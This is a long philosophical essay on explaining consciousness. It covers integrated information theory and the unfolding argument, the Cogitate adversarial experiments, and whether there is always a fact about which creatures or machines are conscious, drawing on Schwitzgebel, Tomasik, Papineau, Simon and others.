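Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to explain something. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, describes telling a friend's four-year-old daughter that snowflakes have six sides because of the angle between the hydrogen atoms in a water molecule. The explanation is correct but means nothing to her. If he told her that elves make snowflakes in the clouds and are very fond of the number six, she might feel that she understood.

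An explanation can be right without being satisfying, and the other way round. Philosophers of science mostly give little weight to the feeling of understanding. On their view, we have explained something when we know what makes a difference to it, well enough to predict and control it. Philosophers of mind tend to want an explanation that would also let an ideal reasoner deduce the thing from more basic facts and see why it had to be so.

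A law that let doctors predict when a patient would become conscious, and bring it about, would go a long way towards explaining consciousness by the first standard, but by the second it would explain nothing until someone could deduce the experience from the state of the brain. McKilliam thinks that choosing the first standard lets scientists continue their work without solving the hard problem, and that philosophers can still ask why experience, unlike digestion, doesn't seem to follow from the physical facts.

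This is also a problem for Yudkowsky's strict standard, on which a question is dissolved only when it no longer feels open. If a story about elves can make a child feel that she understands snowflakes, then the fact that consciousness no longer feels mysterious is weak evidence that we understand it. By the same reasoning, the fact that most people find Graziano's theory unsatisfying is a weak objection to it.

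### Must a law have an explanation?

Someone who believes in a law of consciousness can say that explanations have to stop somewhere. Einstein explained gravity by the curvature of space-time, but we can still ask why mass curves it. If no deeper theory answers that, then it is a basic fact that mass curves space-time. Chalmers thinks a law connecting physical states with experience might be basic in the same way.

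It is reasonable to think that some laws are basic, but harder to believe this of a law linking Φ to consciousness. The laws physicists regard as basic tend to be short and to mention quantities such as mass and distance. Φ takes far more calculation, and its formula has changed several times. Such a complicated rule looks like a consequence of something simpler. A physicalist can't use this reply in any case, because she denies that consciousness and the physical are two different things linked by a basic law.

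A different reply is that measurement can come before explanation. People built useful thermometers before anyone knew what heat was. McKilliam, who also draws on Chang's history, describes how people came to trust thermometers over the rough judgements they started from. Experimenters noticed that the hotter something felt, the more it made a fluid expand, and inferred that one property caused both effects. They could then measure things too hot to touch. If the reading on a working thermometer conflicted with how hot something felt, they could conclude that the feeling was inaccurate.

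McKilliam thinks we might correct reports about experience in the same way. People who say they have mental images tend to show other signs of it. Imagining a picture affects which of two competing pictures they see first and changes the size of their pupils, and scary stories frighten them more than people who report no images. If someone said he had vivid images but showed none of these signs, we might reasonably conclude that he was mistaken.

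The history of the thermometer supports measuring consciousness before we can explain it, but the measurement wouldn't itself be an explanation. The comparison may also fail, because the signs of heat that experimenters relied on had one main cause. The signs of consciousness may have several overlapping causes, including the spread of information through the brain and the brain's monitoring of itself, and researchers disagree about which signs matter most.

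Doctors already use a measure of this kind to help judge whether a patient who can't communicate is conscious. They stimulate the patient's brain and calculate how complex its response is. Integrated information theory inspired the measure, but Schurger and Graziano argue that its success doesn't support the theory much, because brain damage almost never removes experience while leaving everything else intact. An instrument that detected perception or working memory rather than consciousness could therefore classify nearly every patient correctly, yet it might misclassify an octopus.

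### Explaining what an experience is like

Ellia and colleagues think this discussion pays too much attention to what people report. We can report an experience because we have it, and in their view scientists who try to explain the report have mistaken a convenient sign of the experience for the experience itself. Ellia and colleagues want to explain the structure of the experience instead.

Ellia and colleagues give the example of someone looking at a large dark screen on which dozens of dashed ovals flash up at once. She can say that there were many, but not where each one was. An experimenter might conclude that she saw only a handful. Ellia and colleagues reply that she couldn't have seen two ovals as far apart without also being aware of the space between them. They think she experiences a vast number of places at once and can describe only a few.

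They identify four relations that make an experience spatial. Every place overlaps itself, partly overlaps some others, joins with its neighbours to form larger places, and both includes and lies inside other places. They then calculate how the units in a grid affect one another and argue that the same four relations hold among those effects. The relations do not hold in a network with random connections. This adds detail to Tononi's argument about the blank wall and to his claim that an experience is identical to a structure of this kind.

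If this account is right, we could explain why seeing a wall feels extended and smelling vanilla doesn't. Surprisingly, altering the connections between neurons in the visual cortex should also distort the space a person experiences, even if the neurons fire as before. If she lost those connections altogether, her visual space should shrink without her noticing.

But the match between the structures doesn't show that they are identical. A map matches a city in many ways without having any traffic. A realist who accepted every detail of the match could still ask why the structure in the grid feels like anything, and Ellia and colleagues would have to answer that the structure simply is the feeling.

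Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, agree with the theory's supporters about what needs explaining but find a tension in their explanation. The supporters hold that experience is what exists most fundamentally, and that to be physical is only to have effects that a conscious observer could detect. If the physical depends on experience in this way, it is odd to explain experience in physical terms. Signorelli and colleagues also criticize the supporters for relying on simple introspection and not using the methods that philosophers and psychologists have developed for describing experience carefully.

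Ellia and colleagues also accept that how space feels could change while a person's performance stays the same. They have simulated two networks that direct the eyes to a target equally well, one with connections between neighbouring units and one without. According to their theory, only the first could support an experience of space. It isn't clear how an experiment could show that the second network can't support one.

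### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Unfolding Argument* that no experiment could show that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system are connected. Their argument applies to any theory on which it does, including integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory. On recurrent processing theory, we consciously see something when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones. On both theories, a network without loops has no experience.

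A small example shows why this causes trouble. Suppose a circuit has to remember whether a light has flashed. It could do so with a single unit connected to itself. If L(t) is 1 when the light flashes at step t and 0 when it doesn't, the unit's value is

M(t) = M(t − 1) OR L(t), starting from M(0) = 0.

We can get the same results for three steps from three units without a loop:

A = L(1), B = A OR L(2), C = B OR L(3).

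If the light flashes only at the second step, the looped unit gives 0, 1, 1, and so do A, B and C. We have "unfolded" the loop. A longer run needs more units. The example illustrates a general theorem that a network without loops can match the outputs of any looped network, given the same inputs, as closely as we like, though it may need far more neurons.

Conversely, we can start with a network without loops and insert a device with an enormous Φ, such as one that keeps multiplying its state by a matrix like Aaronson's with no repeated rows. If we then add a part that reverses the multiplication, the network's output stays the same, but its Φ is as high as we like. Doerig and colleagues use the same trick to describe a system that reports seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it is smelling ham.

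Their argument is:

1. Experiments on consciousness rely on physical measurements, and these depend in the end on people's reports.
2. For any system with loops, there could be one without loops that has the same inputs and outputs, and the reverse.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems except by looking inside them.
4. We can't assume in advance that some internal activity indicates consciousness, because that is what we are trying to find out.
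5. So if these theorists accept that the unfolded system can be conscious, their theories are false, and if they deny it, no experiment could support them.

Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the parts of a woman's brain that process sound with an implant that has no loops. The implant sends the same signals to the rest of her brain, so she still says that the rain sounds like music. According to the theories they criticise, she may no longer hear the rain.

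They think functionalist theories avoid this problem. If consciousness is the broadcasting of information, then an unfolded brain that still broadcasts information is conscious too, and a functionalist doesn't have to reject its reports about itself.

Defenders of integrated information theory have replied that the unfolding argument assumes what it sets out to prove. According to the blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they accept that two systems with the same inputs and outputs are alike in every way we can measure from outside, "except for consciousness". They also think it is fair to use what we know about the inside of a human being when comparing a person with a sealed box.

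The fourth premise seems to be the weakest. We can't assume at the start that loops indicate consciousness, but we might learn this by studying people whose reports we have reason to trust, and then apply it to other systems, as experimenters did with thermometers. If we could never use facts about a system's internals to judge whether it is conscious, functionalists would have the same problem. Yudkowsky's enormous table of answers has the same inputs and outputs as a person, but it doesn't broadcast anything. A workspace theorist who says that the table isn't conscious has no experiment to confirm it either.

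But the argument limits what evidence from people can show. Doerig and colleagues accept that Φ may well be high in people who are awake and low in those who are deeply asleep. They suggest this is because a brain has to fit inside a skull, and loops save space. If so, Φ would be a good sign of consciousness in people without being consciousness itself, and studying more people wouldn't reveal that.

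Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that if integrated information theory is true, consciousness has no effect on what anyone says. We then couldn't trust people's descriptions of their experience, including the axioms on which Tononi bases the theory. This may go too far, since experience could help produce a woman's words even if an unfolded brain could produce the same words without it. But the argument makes it more pressing for Tononi to pass Chalmers's test by showing how the structure he identifies with experience leads people to describe that experience correctly.

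### What happened when two theories met

McKilliam doubts for other reasons that experiments will show which theory is right. Each theory is about something real in the brain, so each will probably keep producing results. In the difficult cases where two theories disagree, we don't know independently of the theories who is conscious, so each side naturally relies on its own. Global workspace theory, for example, doesn't specify how widely information must spread for a system to be conscious. Information spreads quite widely in a garden snail's nervous system, but we don't know whether that is enough, and the snail can't report whether it is conscious.

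The Cogitate Consortium tried to avoid some of this by having supporters of the rival theories agree on a test beforehand. They designed the experiments with neutral researchers and registered their predictions, and what each result would mean, before collecting the data. The results appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

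The 256 participants looked at pictures that were easy to see. *Open multi-center intracranial electroencephalography dataset with task probing conscious visual perception* describes the version for 38 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. They saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each from one of three angles and for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and had to respond to a few rare targets. Varying the duration let the researchers look for brain activity that lasted as long as the picture did. Other participants had brain scans or recordings of the magnetic fields around their heads.

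Supporters of integrated information theory expected to find the experience in the back of the brain. Supporters of global workspace theory expected the prefrontal cortex to play a large part, with a burst of activity there, called ignition, when a picture appeared and again when it vanished.

| Theory | Fitted the predictions | Did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Integrated information** | Some areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was there | These areas did not stay synchronised with one another |
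| **Global workspace** | Frontal areas carried some information about the picture and synchronised with early visual areas | There was generally no ignition when the picture vanished, and the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some of its features |

Both failures are hard to dismiss. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the pictures appeared, so the instruments could have detected a second burst. The consortium did not declare a winner, and supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

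The experiments show that supporters of these theories can make predictions that turn out wrong. They don't test the most disputed claims. Nobody calculated Φ for a participant's brain, and a theorist who thought consciousness was something else at the back of the brain could have expected the same lasting activity. The results also provide no evidence about whether grids or unfolded networks are conscious, and little about octopuses. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice, which would at least extend the testing to animals that can't describe what they see.

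### Is integrated information theory pseudoscience?

In September 2023, a few months after the consortium announced its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news reports that presented it as a leading, well-tested theory. They argued that the experiments had tested some predictions made by particular theorists, and that these predictions didn't follow from the theory's central claims.

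The argument moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. In *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, a large group of critics argued that the central claims of integrated information theory were untestable even in principle. Tononi and his colleagues replied with *Consciousness or Pseudo-Consciousness?*, which described the dispute as a clash between an approach that begins with experience and one that begins with what a system computes. Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth contributed a third article, *A Science of Consciousness Beyond Pseudo-Science and Pseudo-Consciousness*.

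The critics are right that we can't check whether a grid of XOR gates is conscious. But most theories of consciousness imply either that it is or that it isn't, so if having uncheckable consequences makes a theory pseudoscience, many of the critics' own theories are pseudoscience too. Their more specific complaint, that the predictions in the Cogitate experiments don't follow from the axioms and the formula, is stronger. Tononi could answer it by deriving the predictions.

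### What people want from a theory of consciousness

The people in these disputes often seem to be judging theories by different standards:

- Graziano and the illusionists want a theory to explain why people believe that they have experience and find it mysterious, without any step at which experience simply appears.
- Chalmers wants a law that assigns the right experience, or none, to every physical state. He also wants the mechanism behind experience to help produce our judgements about it.
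- Aaronson wants a theory to agree with us about people and rocks before he trusts it about fish.
- Tononi, Ellia and their colleagues want the structure of an experience to match a structure in the brain, whatever the system can do or say.
- Doerig and colleagues want a theory to explain consciousness by what it does, so that it treats a brain and its unfolded copy alike.
- Many philosophers of science would settle for a theory that predicts and controls consciousness, even if it leaves us puzzled.

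Some of these demands are compatible. A workspace theorist could try to satisfy both Aaronson and Doerig, and everyone would welcome better predictions about patients who can't speak. Other demands conflict. Tononi's theory implies that a brain and its unfolded copy differ in experience, and Doerig counts that as a reason to reject it. The theory also implies that a grid can be conscious. Aaronson treats this as a refutation, while Tononi thinks surprising conclusions about grids are acceptable in a theory based on experience.

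Graziano avoids an unexplained step by explaining why people believe they have experience, not experience itself. Chalmers tries to explain experience itself, and may have to accept a basic law that has no explanation. A physicalist who wants to explain experience without such a law has to defend an identity between experience and something physical, and she still needs a reason to choose one identity over another when both fit everything people say.

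## Whether there is always a fact about who is conscious

Suppose biologists can trace every signal in the octopus from the acid to the grooming, and know which of our processes it shares and which it lacks. Two of them accept this whole account but still disagree about whether the octopus is conscious. Perhaps one of them is wrong. Or perhaps no fact settles the question, as when two people know that a man is exactly 5 feet 10 inches but disagree about whether he is tall.

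An octopus differs from us in so many ways that it is hard to say what the biologists are arguing about. It is easier to start with a person and take away one feature at a time.

### From a woman to twenty lines of code

A woman touches a hot pan. Let us grant that global workspace theory is right about people, so that she feels the burn when her brain broadcasts the information to its systems for memory, planning, speech and so on. Say there are a hundred of these systems (the number is invented, and nothing depends on it). We can then describe a series of simpler things that also respond to heat:

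| | What receives the message that something is hot |
|---|---|
| **The woman** | A hundred systems in her brain |
| **The copy** | The same hundred systems, built from silicon chips |
| **The silent copy** | Sixty systems, with none for speech or for thoughts about its own mind |
| **The robot** | Ten systems, which let it learn where hot things are and keep away from them |
| **The program** | Three short routines |
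| **The thermostat** | One switch |

The program has sensors for heat, light and sound, each giving a number from 0 to 9. It finds the highest reading and passes that sensor's name to its three routines. If the readings are 7, 3 and 5, one routine adds "heat" and the current position to a list, another reverses the wheels, and the last prints "heat" on a screen. This crude program would take about twenty lines of code, but like the brain's workspace, it holds one signal at a time and makes it available to the rest of the system.

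An engineer could turn the copy into the thermostat by gradually simplifying the receiving systems and removing them one at a time. Suppose everyone has the wiring diagrams and code for every version. The woman is conscious, and hardly anyone thinks the thermostat is. Where in this series does consciousness end?

### Tables and whale oil

Tomasik thinks that consciousness ends wherever we decide to stop using the word. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he compares a wooden table with a flat rock on a beach. The rock isn't a table, but it can serve as one if someone eats a picnic from it. Nobody expects that studying the rock would reveal whether it was really a table during the picnic. Tomasik thinks that "is it conscious?" is the same kind of question. Each thing in our series is more or less like the cases we had in mind when we learned the word. Even an atom is very slightly like a table,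 since it has mass and can sit on top of another atom. In the same way, he is willing to say that a rock resembles a conscious mind to some tiny degree that we can ignore.

Tomasik applies this view to animals in *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014). Sneddon and her colleagues treat an animal's responses to injury as evidence of pain, which may or may not be present. Tomasik thinks those responses, together with the animal's internal processing, are part of what we mean by "pain". He accepts that behaviour can still be evidence of internal processing we haven't examined. But once we have examined it, as we have for the robot, he thinks there is nothing more to infer.

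The comparison with tables works only if consciousness is nothing more than a collection of features we can list, which realists deny. Adriano Mannino raised this objection with Tomasik, saying that he knows what pain is because he sometimes has it, that he means *this* by the word, and that algorithms aren't part of the definition. Tomasik replied that we could define "electron" by pointing at an electron because all electrons are alike, but that no two minds are. Someone who defines pain by pointing at her own hasn't specified how similar another creature's state must be to count as pain.

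Papineau keeps the idea of pointing but develops this difficulty. In his story, the Inuit had a word for whale oil, and traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked just like it. The word applied to the new product if it referred to anything that looked and burned that way, but not if it referred to a substance that comes from whales. Speakers had never needed to choose, so probably neither answer was correct. Similarly, when the woman thinks about *this* burn, she may be pointing at a process in her neurons or at the way that process is organised. The two always occur together in her, but the copy has only the organisation. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau concludes that science will never pinpoint the material property that constitutes being in pain, or being conscious at all. He thinks this is because the idea of pain is vague, not because the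 facts are hidden from scientists. According to *No way into Moggy's mind*, a Times Higher Education review of his book, he thinks that even an omniscient God could not decide whether an octopus feels pain.

Papineau's difficulty therefore arises at the copy, before we have removed anything. Tomasik's table makes trouble further down, where the systems become too simple.

Jacy Reese Anthis has a more general argument, for a view he calls consciousness semanticism. He points out that definitions such as "what it is like to be" something are vague, while the question "is this entity conscious?" seems to require a precise yes or no. He concludes that consciousness, in the sense such questions imply, doesn't exist. He intends the argument to work without analogies to tables or to life. But "bald" is also vague, and "is this man bald?" is also a yes-or-no question, yet bald men exist and most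 questions about baldness have good answers. Anthis therefore needs the further claim that no fact about experience makes the definition more precise than it looks, and realists think there is such a fact.

Carruthers starts from the theory we have granted. In The Brains Blog's *The Negative Semantic Argument*, he says that broadcasting in the human brain is all or nothing, because activity either reaches the threshold for ignition or doesn't. He also thinks that experience has no degrees. Someone half asleep has dim experiences, but it is definitely like something to have them. But in other species, the systems that receive the broadcast resemble ours to different degrees and in different respects. The way we think about our own experience doesn't settle how much resemblance is enough for consciousness. We could require fifty receiving systems, but that number would be a stipulation. So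 Carruthers thinks there is no fact about whether animals are conscious, and he would presumably say the same about the robot.

One reader asked Carruthers about people who can't understand language or can't introspect because of brain damage, since we normally regard them as conscious. Carruthers answered that what we normally think is irrelevant. He accepted that there may be no fact about whether some of these patients, or human infants, are conscious. Another reader, Eric Thomson, objected that if a cat does have experiences but we can't establish this with our concepts, we should say that we don't know whether it is conscious, not that there is no fact. Carruthers replied that this assumes experience is some property beyond those we can describe from outside.

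Both seem to be right. If there is no further property, then once we have completely described the cat, we only have to choose which words to use. If there is one, the cat may have it even if our words are vague. So arguments about vague words can't show that there is no further property, because they work only if we already assume there isn't one.

### Neither conscious nor not conscious

Schwitzgebel thinks that "conscious" refers to an obvious property, which we can pick out by noticing what a pinch on the hand, the sight of a page and a tune in the head have in common. But he also thinks that some creatures neither definitely have this property nor definitely lack it.

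We can see why by applying an old puzzle about heaps of sand to our series. Let C(n) mean that a system with n receivers is conscious.

1. C(100) is true.
2. Removing a single receiver never makes the difference, so if C(n) is true, C(n − 1) is true.
3. Therefore C(1) is true, and the thermostat is conscious.

We can respond in four ways. We can accept the conclusion and say that everything is conscious, or deny the starting point and say that nothing is. We can say that removing one particular receiver, perhaps the forty-first, makes the difference. Or we can say that for some intermediate numbers of receivers, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the system is conscious.

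Schwitzgebel finds it hard to believe that everything is conscious or that nothing is, and he thinks neither claim avoids the problem. A panpsychist who says that every electron is conscious still has to say which collections of electrons are conscious. Someone who rejects the philosophers' idea of consciousness will still want a word for what awake adults have and rocks lack, and that word will need a boundary too.

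The remaining options are a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems, or borderline cases. Workspace theory doesn't specify how widely information must spread, and nothing in it suggests that 41 receivers would be enough and 40 too few. Schwitzgebel thinks most other scientific theories of consciousness also lack a precise threshold. They require a creature to have flexible enough learning, or a rich enough model of itself.

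Defenders of a sharp line can point to water, which cools gradually and then freezes. But many of water's properties change together when it freezes. If consciousness began the same way, memory, attention and planning should all change at once. Ignition suggests that this may happen in some cases, but to rule out borderline cases, it would have to happen every time, including when people fall asleep or come round from an anaesthetic, as every fetus develops, and between one species and the next. The evidence doesn't seem to fit this. Defenders could instead say that consciousness switches on suddenly while little else changes, but then it would hardly affect what a creature does.

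She could also say that the forty-first receiver adds only the faintest possible experience, such as a grey dot. This would still be definitely different from no experience, just as having one penny is different from having no money. Schwitzgebel asks which creature has so little consciousness. A lizard's visual system distinguishes many things, so if a lizard sees consciously at all, we would expect it to see more than a dot. The same goes for a robot that can distinguish dozens of objects. To find something simple enough to have only the minimum, we would have to count things like thermostats as conscious, which is close to panpsychism.

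Schwitzgebel therefore expects borderline cases somewhere, though he doesn't insist on any particular one. Snails might be borderline. So might a person's experience of a picture shown briefly before another image masks it. People usually see the picture if it lasts 200 milliseconds and usually don't if it lasts 30, and in between they are often unsure. Machines would provide more examples. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, he notes that engineers don't need to make information available to either every part of a system or none. They could build a workspace in which each message reaches a different subset of the parts.

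On this view, "conscious" is like "green". Some shades of turquoise are neither green nor not green, but grass is green without anyone having to decide that it is. Tomasik would say that we draw the boundaries of both words. Schwitzgebel can agree about the borderline cases and still think that people who deny that dogs are conscious are making a factual mistake about dogs.

Allowing borderline cases of consciousness can also weaken the case for conscious machines. Chalmers has argued that if we replaced a woman's neurons with chips one at a time, the resulting system would be conscious. He finds it hard to believe that her experience would suddenly stop, or that it would fade while she sincerely insisted that it was as vivid as ever. Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025) shows that one could reject this argument by assuming that consciousness is vague at its boundaries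 and that conscious brain activity has a certain holistic structure.

### A dim light is still on

It is hard to imagine a snail that is only borderline conscious, because it seems that the snail either feels something, however faint, or feels nothing. Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares consciousness to a light, which can be bright or dim but is on if it gives off any light at all. He accepts that experience can be faint or confused, and that it can be vague whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle. So even if he is right, the octopus may have definitely felt something without there being a definite answer to whether the acid hurt it.

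Simon argues as follows:

1. Whenever something is a borderline case of a word, there is a description of it that would show a competent speaker why.
2. No physical description could do this for "conscious", because someone who understands the word can always conceive of a zombie that fits the description.
3. No description in terms of experience could do it either.
4. So nothing is a borderline case of "conscious".

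If we know that a man is 5 feet 10 inches, we can see why he is a borderline case of "tall" among ordinary European men. But we can fully understand that a machine in the middle of our series sends its messages to 40 systems and still think that it feels nothing. Simon says that a message on the cusp of global broadcast doesn't qualify. Calling the machine's state "half an experience" wouldn't help, because we would only be describing the case as borderline without showing why it is.

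Michael Antony had argued for a similar conclusion in *Are Our Concepts Conscious State and Conscious Creature Vague?* (2008). To understand "bald" as a vague word, we have to be able to imagine a row of men with less and less hair. Antony thinks we have no counterpart to hair in the case of consciousness. The number of receivers won't work, because dualists and physicalists share the idea of consciousness, and that idea doesn't involve receivers. Having a point of view won't work either, since anything that has one is already conscious.

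Schwitzgebel replies that it is impossible to imagine a borderline experience. People who try want to know what it would be like, but a borderline state isn't definitely like anything. Similarly, if we looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only definitely bald men, we would see no borderline cases, but it would be wrong to conclude that there were none.

Papineau adds an explanation in his review of Michael Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. When we imagine an experience from the inside, we put ourselves in a state that resembles it. If we managed to do this for a borderline experience, our imagining would be only borderline conscious. We can also imagine a state from the outside, by thinking about a message that reaches 40 systems. If consciousness is broadcasting, we have just thought about a borderline case, although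 we may not recognise it as one.

These replies explain why we would find borderline consciousness so hard to imagine even if it existed, but they don't show that it exists. Schwitzgebel argues that it does by pointing to how gradually brains and creatures differ from one another. He also doubts that our present idea of consciousness is good enough to settle the matter. In 1500, people might have thought that there were metals halfway between lead and gold, and that everything was either alive or not. They would have been wrong about the metals, and viruses cast doubt on the other belief. Antony agrees that our idea of consciousness could similarly change as we learn more.

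Simon's first premise seems doubtful for a similar reason. A physicalist who thinks we can discover only by investigation that experience is broadcasting will expect some borderline cases that nobody can recognise just by understanding the word. Simon thinks that even for "water", the rules for using the word determine which mixtures are borderline, whether or not speakers agree about the rules. He thinks "conscious" is unusual because hardly any rules connect it with physical descriptions. But it is odd to infer from this that there is a sharp line in nature. If nothing about the word connects it with any particular amount of broadcasting, we could just as well conclude that nothing settles whether it applies to the robot. Simon's conclusion doesn't exclude this, because he distinguishes borderline cases, which competent speakers can recognise, from cases that are indeterminate in some other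 way. Papineau's whale oil could still be a case of the second kind.

### What a sharp line would cost

In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argued that if our idea of a conscious state is sharp and also correct, many familiar theories are false, including the versions of physicalism, functionalism and dualism that tie experience to some complex physical or functional property. Broadcasting to many systems is a property of this kind, so someone who believes in a sharp line can't simply add that belief to the theory we granted at the start.

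Philip Goff argues that dualists who accept the zombie argument, and who think that vagueness comes from our words, have to hold that it is never vague whether something is conscious. He imagines God turning Lot's wife into a pillar of salt by altering one particle at a time. On the dualists' view, either the pillar is conscious or her experience stopped when God altered a single particle. The second possibility would require an extraordinarily specific law of nature. Goff compares it to a law that blue balloons turn pink when they consist of 42% of one rubber, 38% of another and 20% of a third, and only at one exact thickness and diameter, which nobody would believe was a basic law. He concludes that these dualists should say that the pillar is conscious.

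If they are right, experience does not end anywhere in our series. Goff allows one exception, for very small things, because a law requiring at least four particles for consciousness would not be so arbitrary.

A dualist could accept the strange law and hold that the pillar is unconscious. Physicists already accept constants whose values look arbitrary, but those constants are few and apply everywhere. This law would have to distinguish between two arrangements of many billions of particles that differ by a single particle.

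Tye tries to keep a sharp line between what is conscious and what isn't, without giving rocks minds. According to Schwitzgebel's post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye used to hold that consciousness has borderline cases. He now thinks that the smallest physical things all have a basic, contentless form of consciousness, which he writes as "consciousness*" and which is never vague. A larger thing gets consciousness* from its parts only when they form representations that are "poised" to guide action and thought. A tree has no such representations, so it isn't conscious. But as Papineau points out, Tye admits that it can be vague whether a representation is poised. The robot's message that something is hot guides its movements and a little of its planning, but hardly anything else. If consciousness* either passes to the whole robot or doesn't, it must pass at some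 exact amount of guidance, and this looks as arbitrary as the forty-first receiver.

Some philosophers think every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can find, so there is a precise height at which a man becomes tall. They would say there is always a fact about who is conscious too. Most realists want more than this, because they think a creature that feels is vastly different from one that doesn't, whereas two men on either side of the boundary for "tall" are almost the same height.

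### What an experiment on bees could tell them

Birch proposed showing bees something so briefly that a person would perceive it only unconsciously, and seeing whether several abilities disappear together. Everyone in this dispute has a reason to want the experiment done.

Suppose the bees lose the abilities together. They can no longer connect a colour with a delayed reward, reverse a habit quickly, or combine colour with smell, but they still learn the simplest associations. Biologists would have evidence that something in a bee switches on and off as a unit, as broadcasting does in people. Simon could take this as evidence that bees have experience. Schwitzgebel could move bees from the grey area towards the clear cases of consciousness, and Carruthers could add another way they resemble us. Tomasik would have learned something about bees, but wouldn't take it as a sign of any further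 fact.

Suppose instead that each ability disappears at a different point. Bees might need a flash of 60 milliseconds to connect a colour with a later reward, 40 to reverse a habit and 20 to combine colour with smell (these numbers are invented too). This would suggest that no single switch turns on all three abilities, and we might expect this pattern if bees were borderline conscious of a 40-millisecond flash. But someone who believes in a sharp line could still say that experience begins at 20 milliseconds, at 60 or somewhere else, and the results wouldn't show which is right.

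The robot shows the limit of the method more clearly. An engineer could design it so that the same three abilities all depend on the broadcast message and fail together whenever a signal is too brief. The robot would then pass Birch's test, but anyone who had read its code would already know that. The experiment is informative about bees because we don't know how they work and nobody designed them to pass it. Two people who know exactly how the robot works but disagree about whether it is conscious would learn nothing from the result.

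### Conscious cars

In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) thinks we will soon be arguing about real systems of this kind. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, a leading defender of workspace theory, and two colleagues argued in 2017 that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few fairly simple changes. Block, Anil Seth and Peter Godfrey-Smith emphasise biology and think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. Dehaene could agree with them about how such a car works and still disagree about whether it feels anything. AI researchers are also divided. In a 2024 survey of 582 of them, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100.

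Schwitzgebel assumes that these people disagree about something substantive and not just about how to use the word "conscious". He notes that a wrong answer could lead us to mistreat beings that can suffer or to sacrifice human interests to things that can't. Tomasik could agree that the stakes are high. Much also depends on whether the law treats a seventeen-year-old as an adult, but nobody thinks there is a hidden fact about when adulthood begins. So the stakes give us a reason to settle the matter carefully, but they don't show that there is a fact to discover.

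Schwitzgebel argues for borderline consciousness but doesn't consider his case proven. He lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness, including that every experience is definitely present or definitely absent. A car might be halfway to having experience, but only if that feature isn't essential.

### Deciding what to care about

Tomasik thinks that once everyone has read the code, the remaining disagreement is about what to care about. Consciousness would then be like free will, where the remaining question was what wrongdoers deserve. He suggests defining a conscious emotion as a physical process that he cares about morally. On this definition, asking whether insects suffer means asking whether the processes in their brains are similar enough to our suffering that we want to care about them. Finding out what those processes are is still ordinary science. As an extreme case,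 he imagines a short program with a variable called "pleasure" set to "infinity", and he doesn't think running it would add anything good to the world.

A friend complained to Tomasik that it was arbitrary to care about some movements of particles and not others. Tomasik agreed, but he didn't think a further fact would help. If physicists discovered a special pain particle, we could still ask why anyone should care about it. And if the only non-physical thing in the universe were the feeling of putting one's foot into Silly Putty, he doubted we would care only about that feeling.

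The Silly Putty needn't trouble realists. They care about the woman's burn because it hurts her, not because it is non-physical, and many of them think it is physical. They also think it would be just as bad if nobody else minded. If the robot's burn hurts too, it is also bad, whatever we call it. On this view, our concern should depend on whether the robot feels anything, so we need to find that out first. If we can't, we have to act without knowing, as people often do.

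History gives the realist some support. People who thought that only humans were conscious treated dogs accordingly, and it is natural to say that they were wrong about the dogs. Taken literally, Tomasik's definition implies that dogs would stop having conscious emotions if he stopped caring about them. He could avoid this by letting his present values fix the meaning of the words. But then someone with different values who said that dogs don't suffer wouldn't be contradicting Tomasik, and such a person certainly seems to be contradicting him. Tomasik compares this with justice. People who define justice differently can still usefully argue about whether a society is just, because they are also arguing about which definition to use. This makes his view more plausible, but a realist will say that a definition could not settle whether a dog is in pain.

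Gough, in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, goes further and argues that a system's moral status is part of what determines whether it is conscious. Most realists would say he has this backwards. Simon, for instance, mentions the common view that the moral status of fish, fetuses and people in vegetative states depends on whether they are conscious. He thinks that whether their moral status could be borderline probably depends on whether their consciousness could be. If he is right that their consciousness couldn't be borderline, we may have to say that each fish either has this kind of moral status or doesn't.

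The two approaches can lead to the same decision. Suppose a factory is going to burn a thousand robots. A realist thinks there is a 10% chance that the robots feel pain, and that if they do, their pain is as bad as a person's. Suppose also that Tomasik has read the robots' code and decides to give each one a tenth of the concern he would give a person. Both could treat burning the thousand robots as if it were burning a hundred people.

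But the realist thinks the true figure is either a thousand or none. She would very much want to find out which, and she would be horrified to learn afterwards that it was a thousand. Tomasik has nothing more to find out about the robots. He might change his mind after thinking harder about what he values, but he wouldn't think he had been wrong about what was happening in the factory.

Her position is the less comfortable of the two if Block is right that we have no idea what evidence could tell us whether something so unlike us is conscious. She believes there is an answer and that it matters enormously, but she has already read the code and would not know what other evidence to look for.
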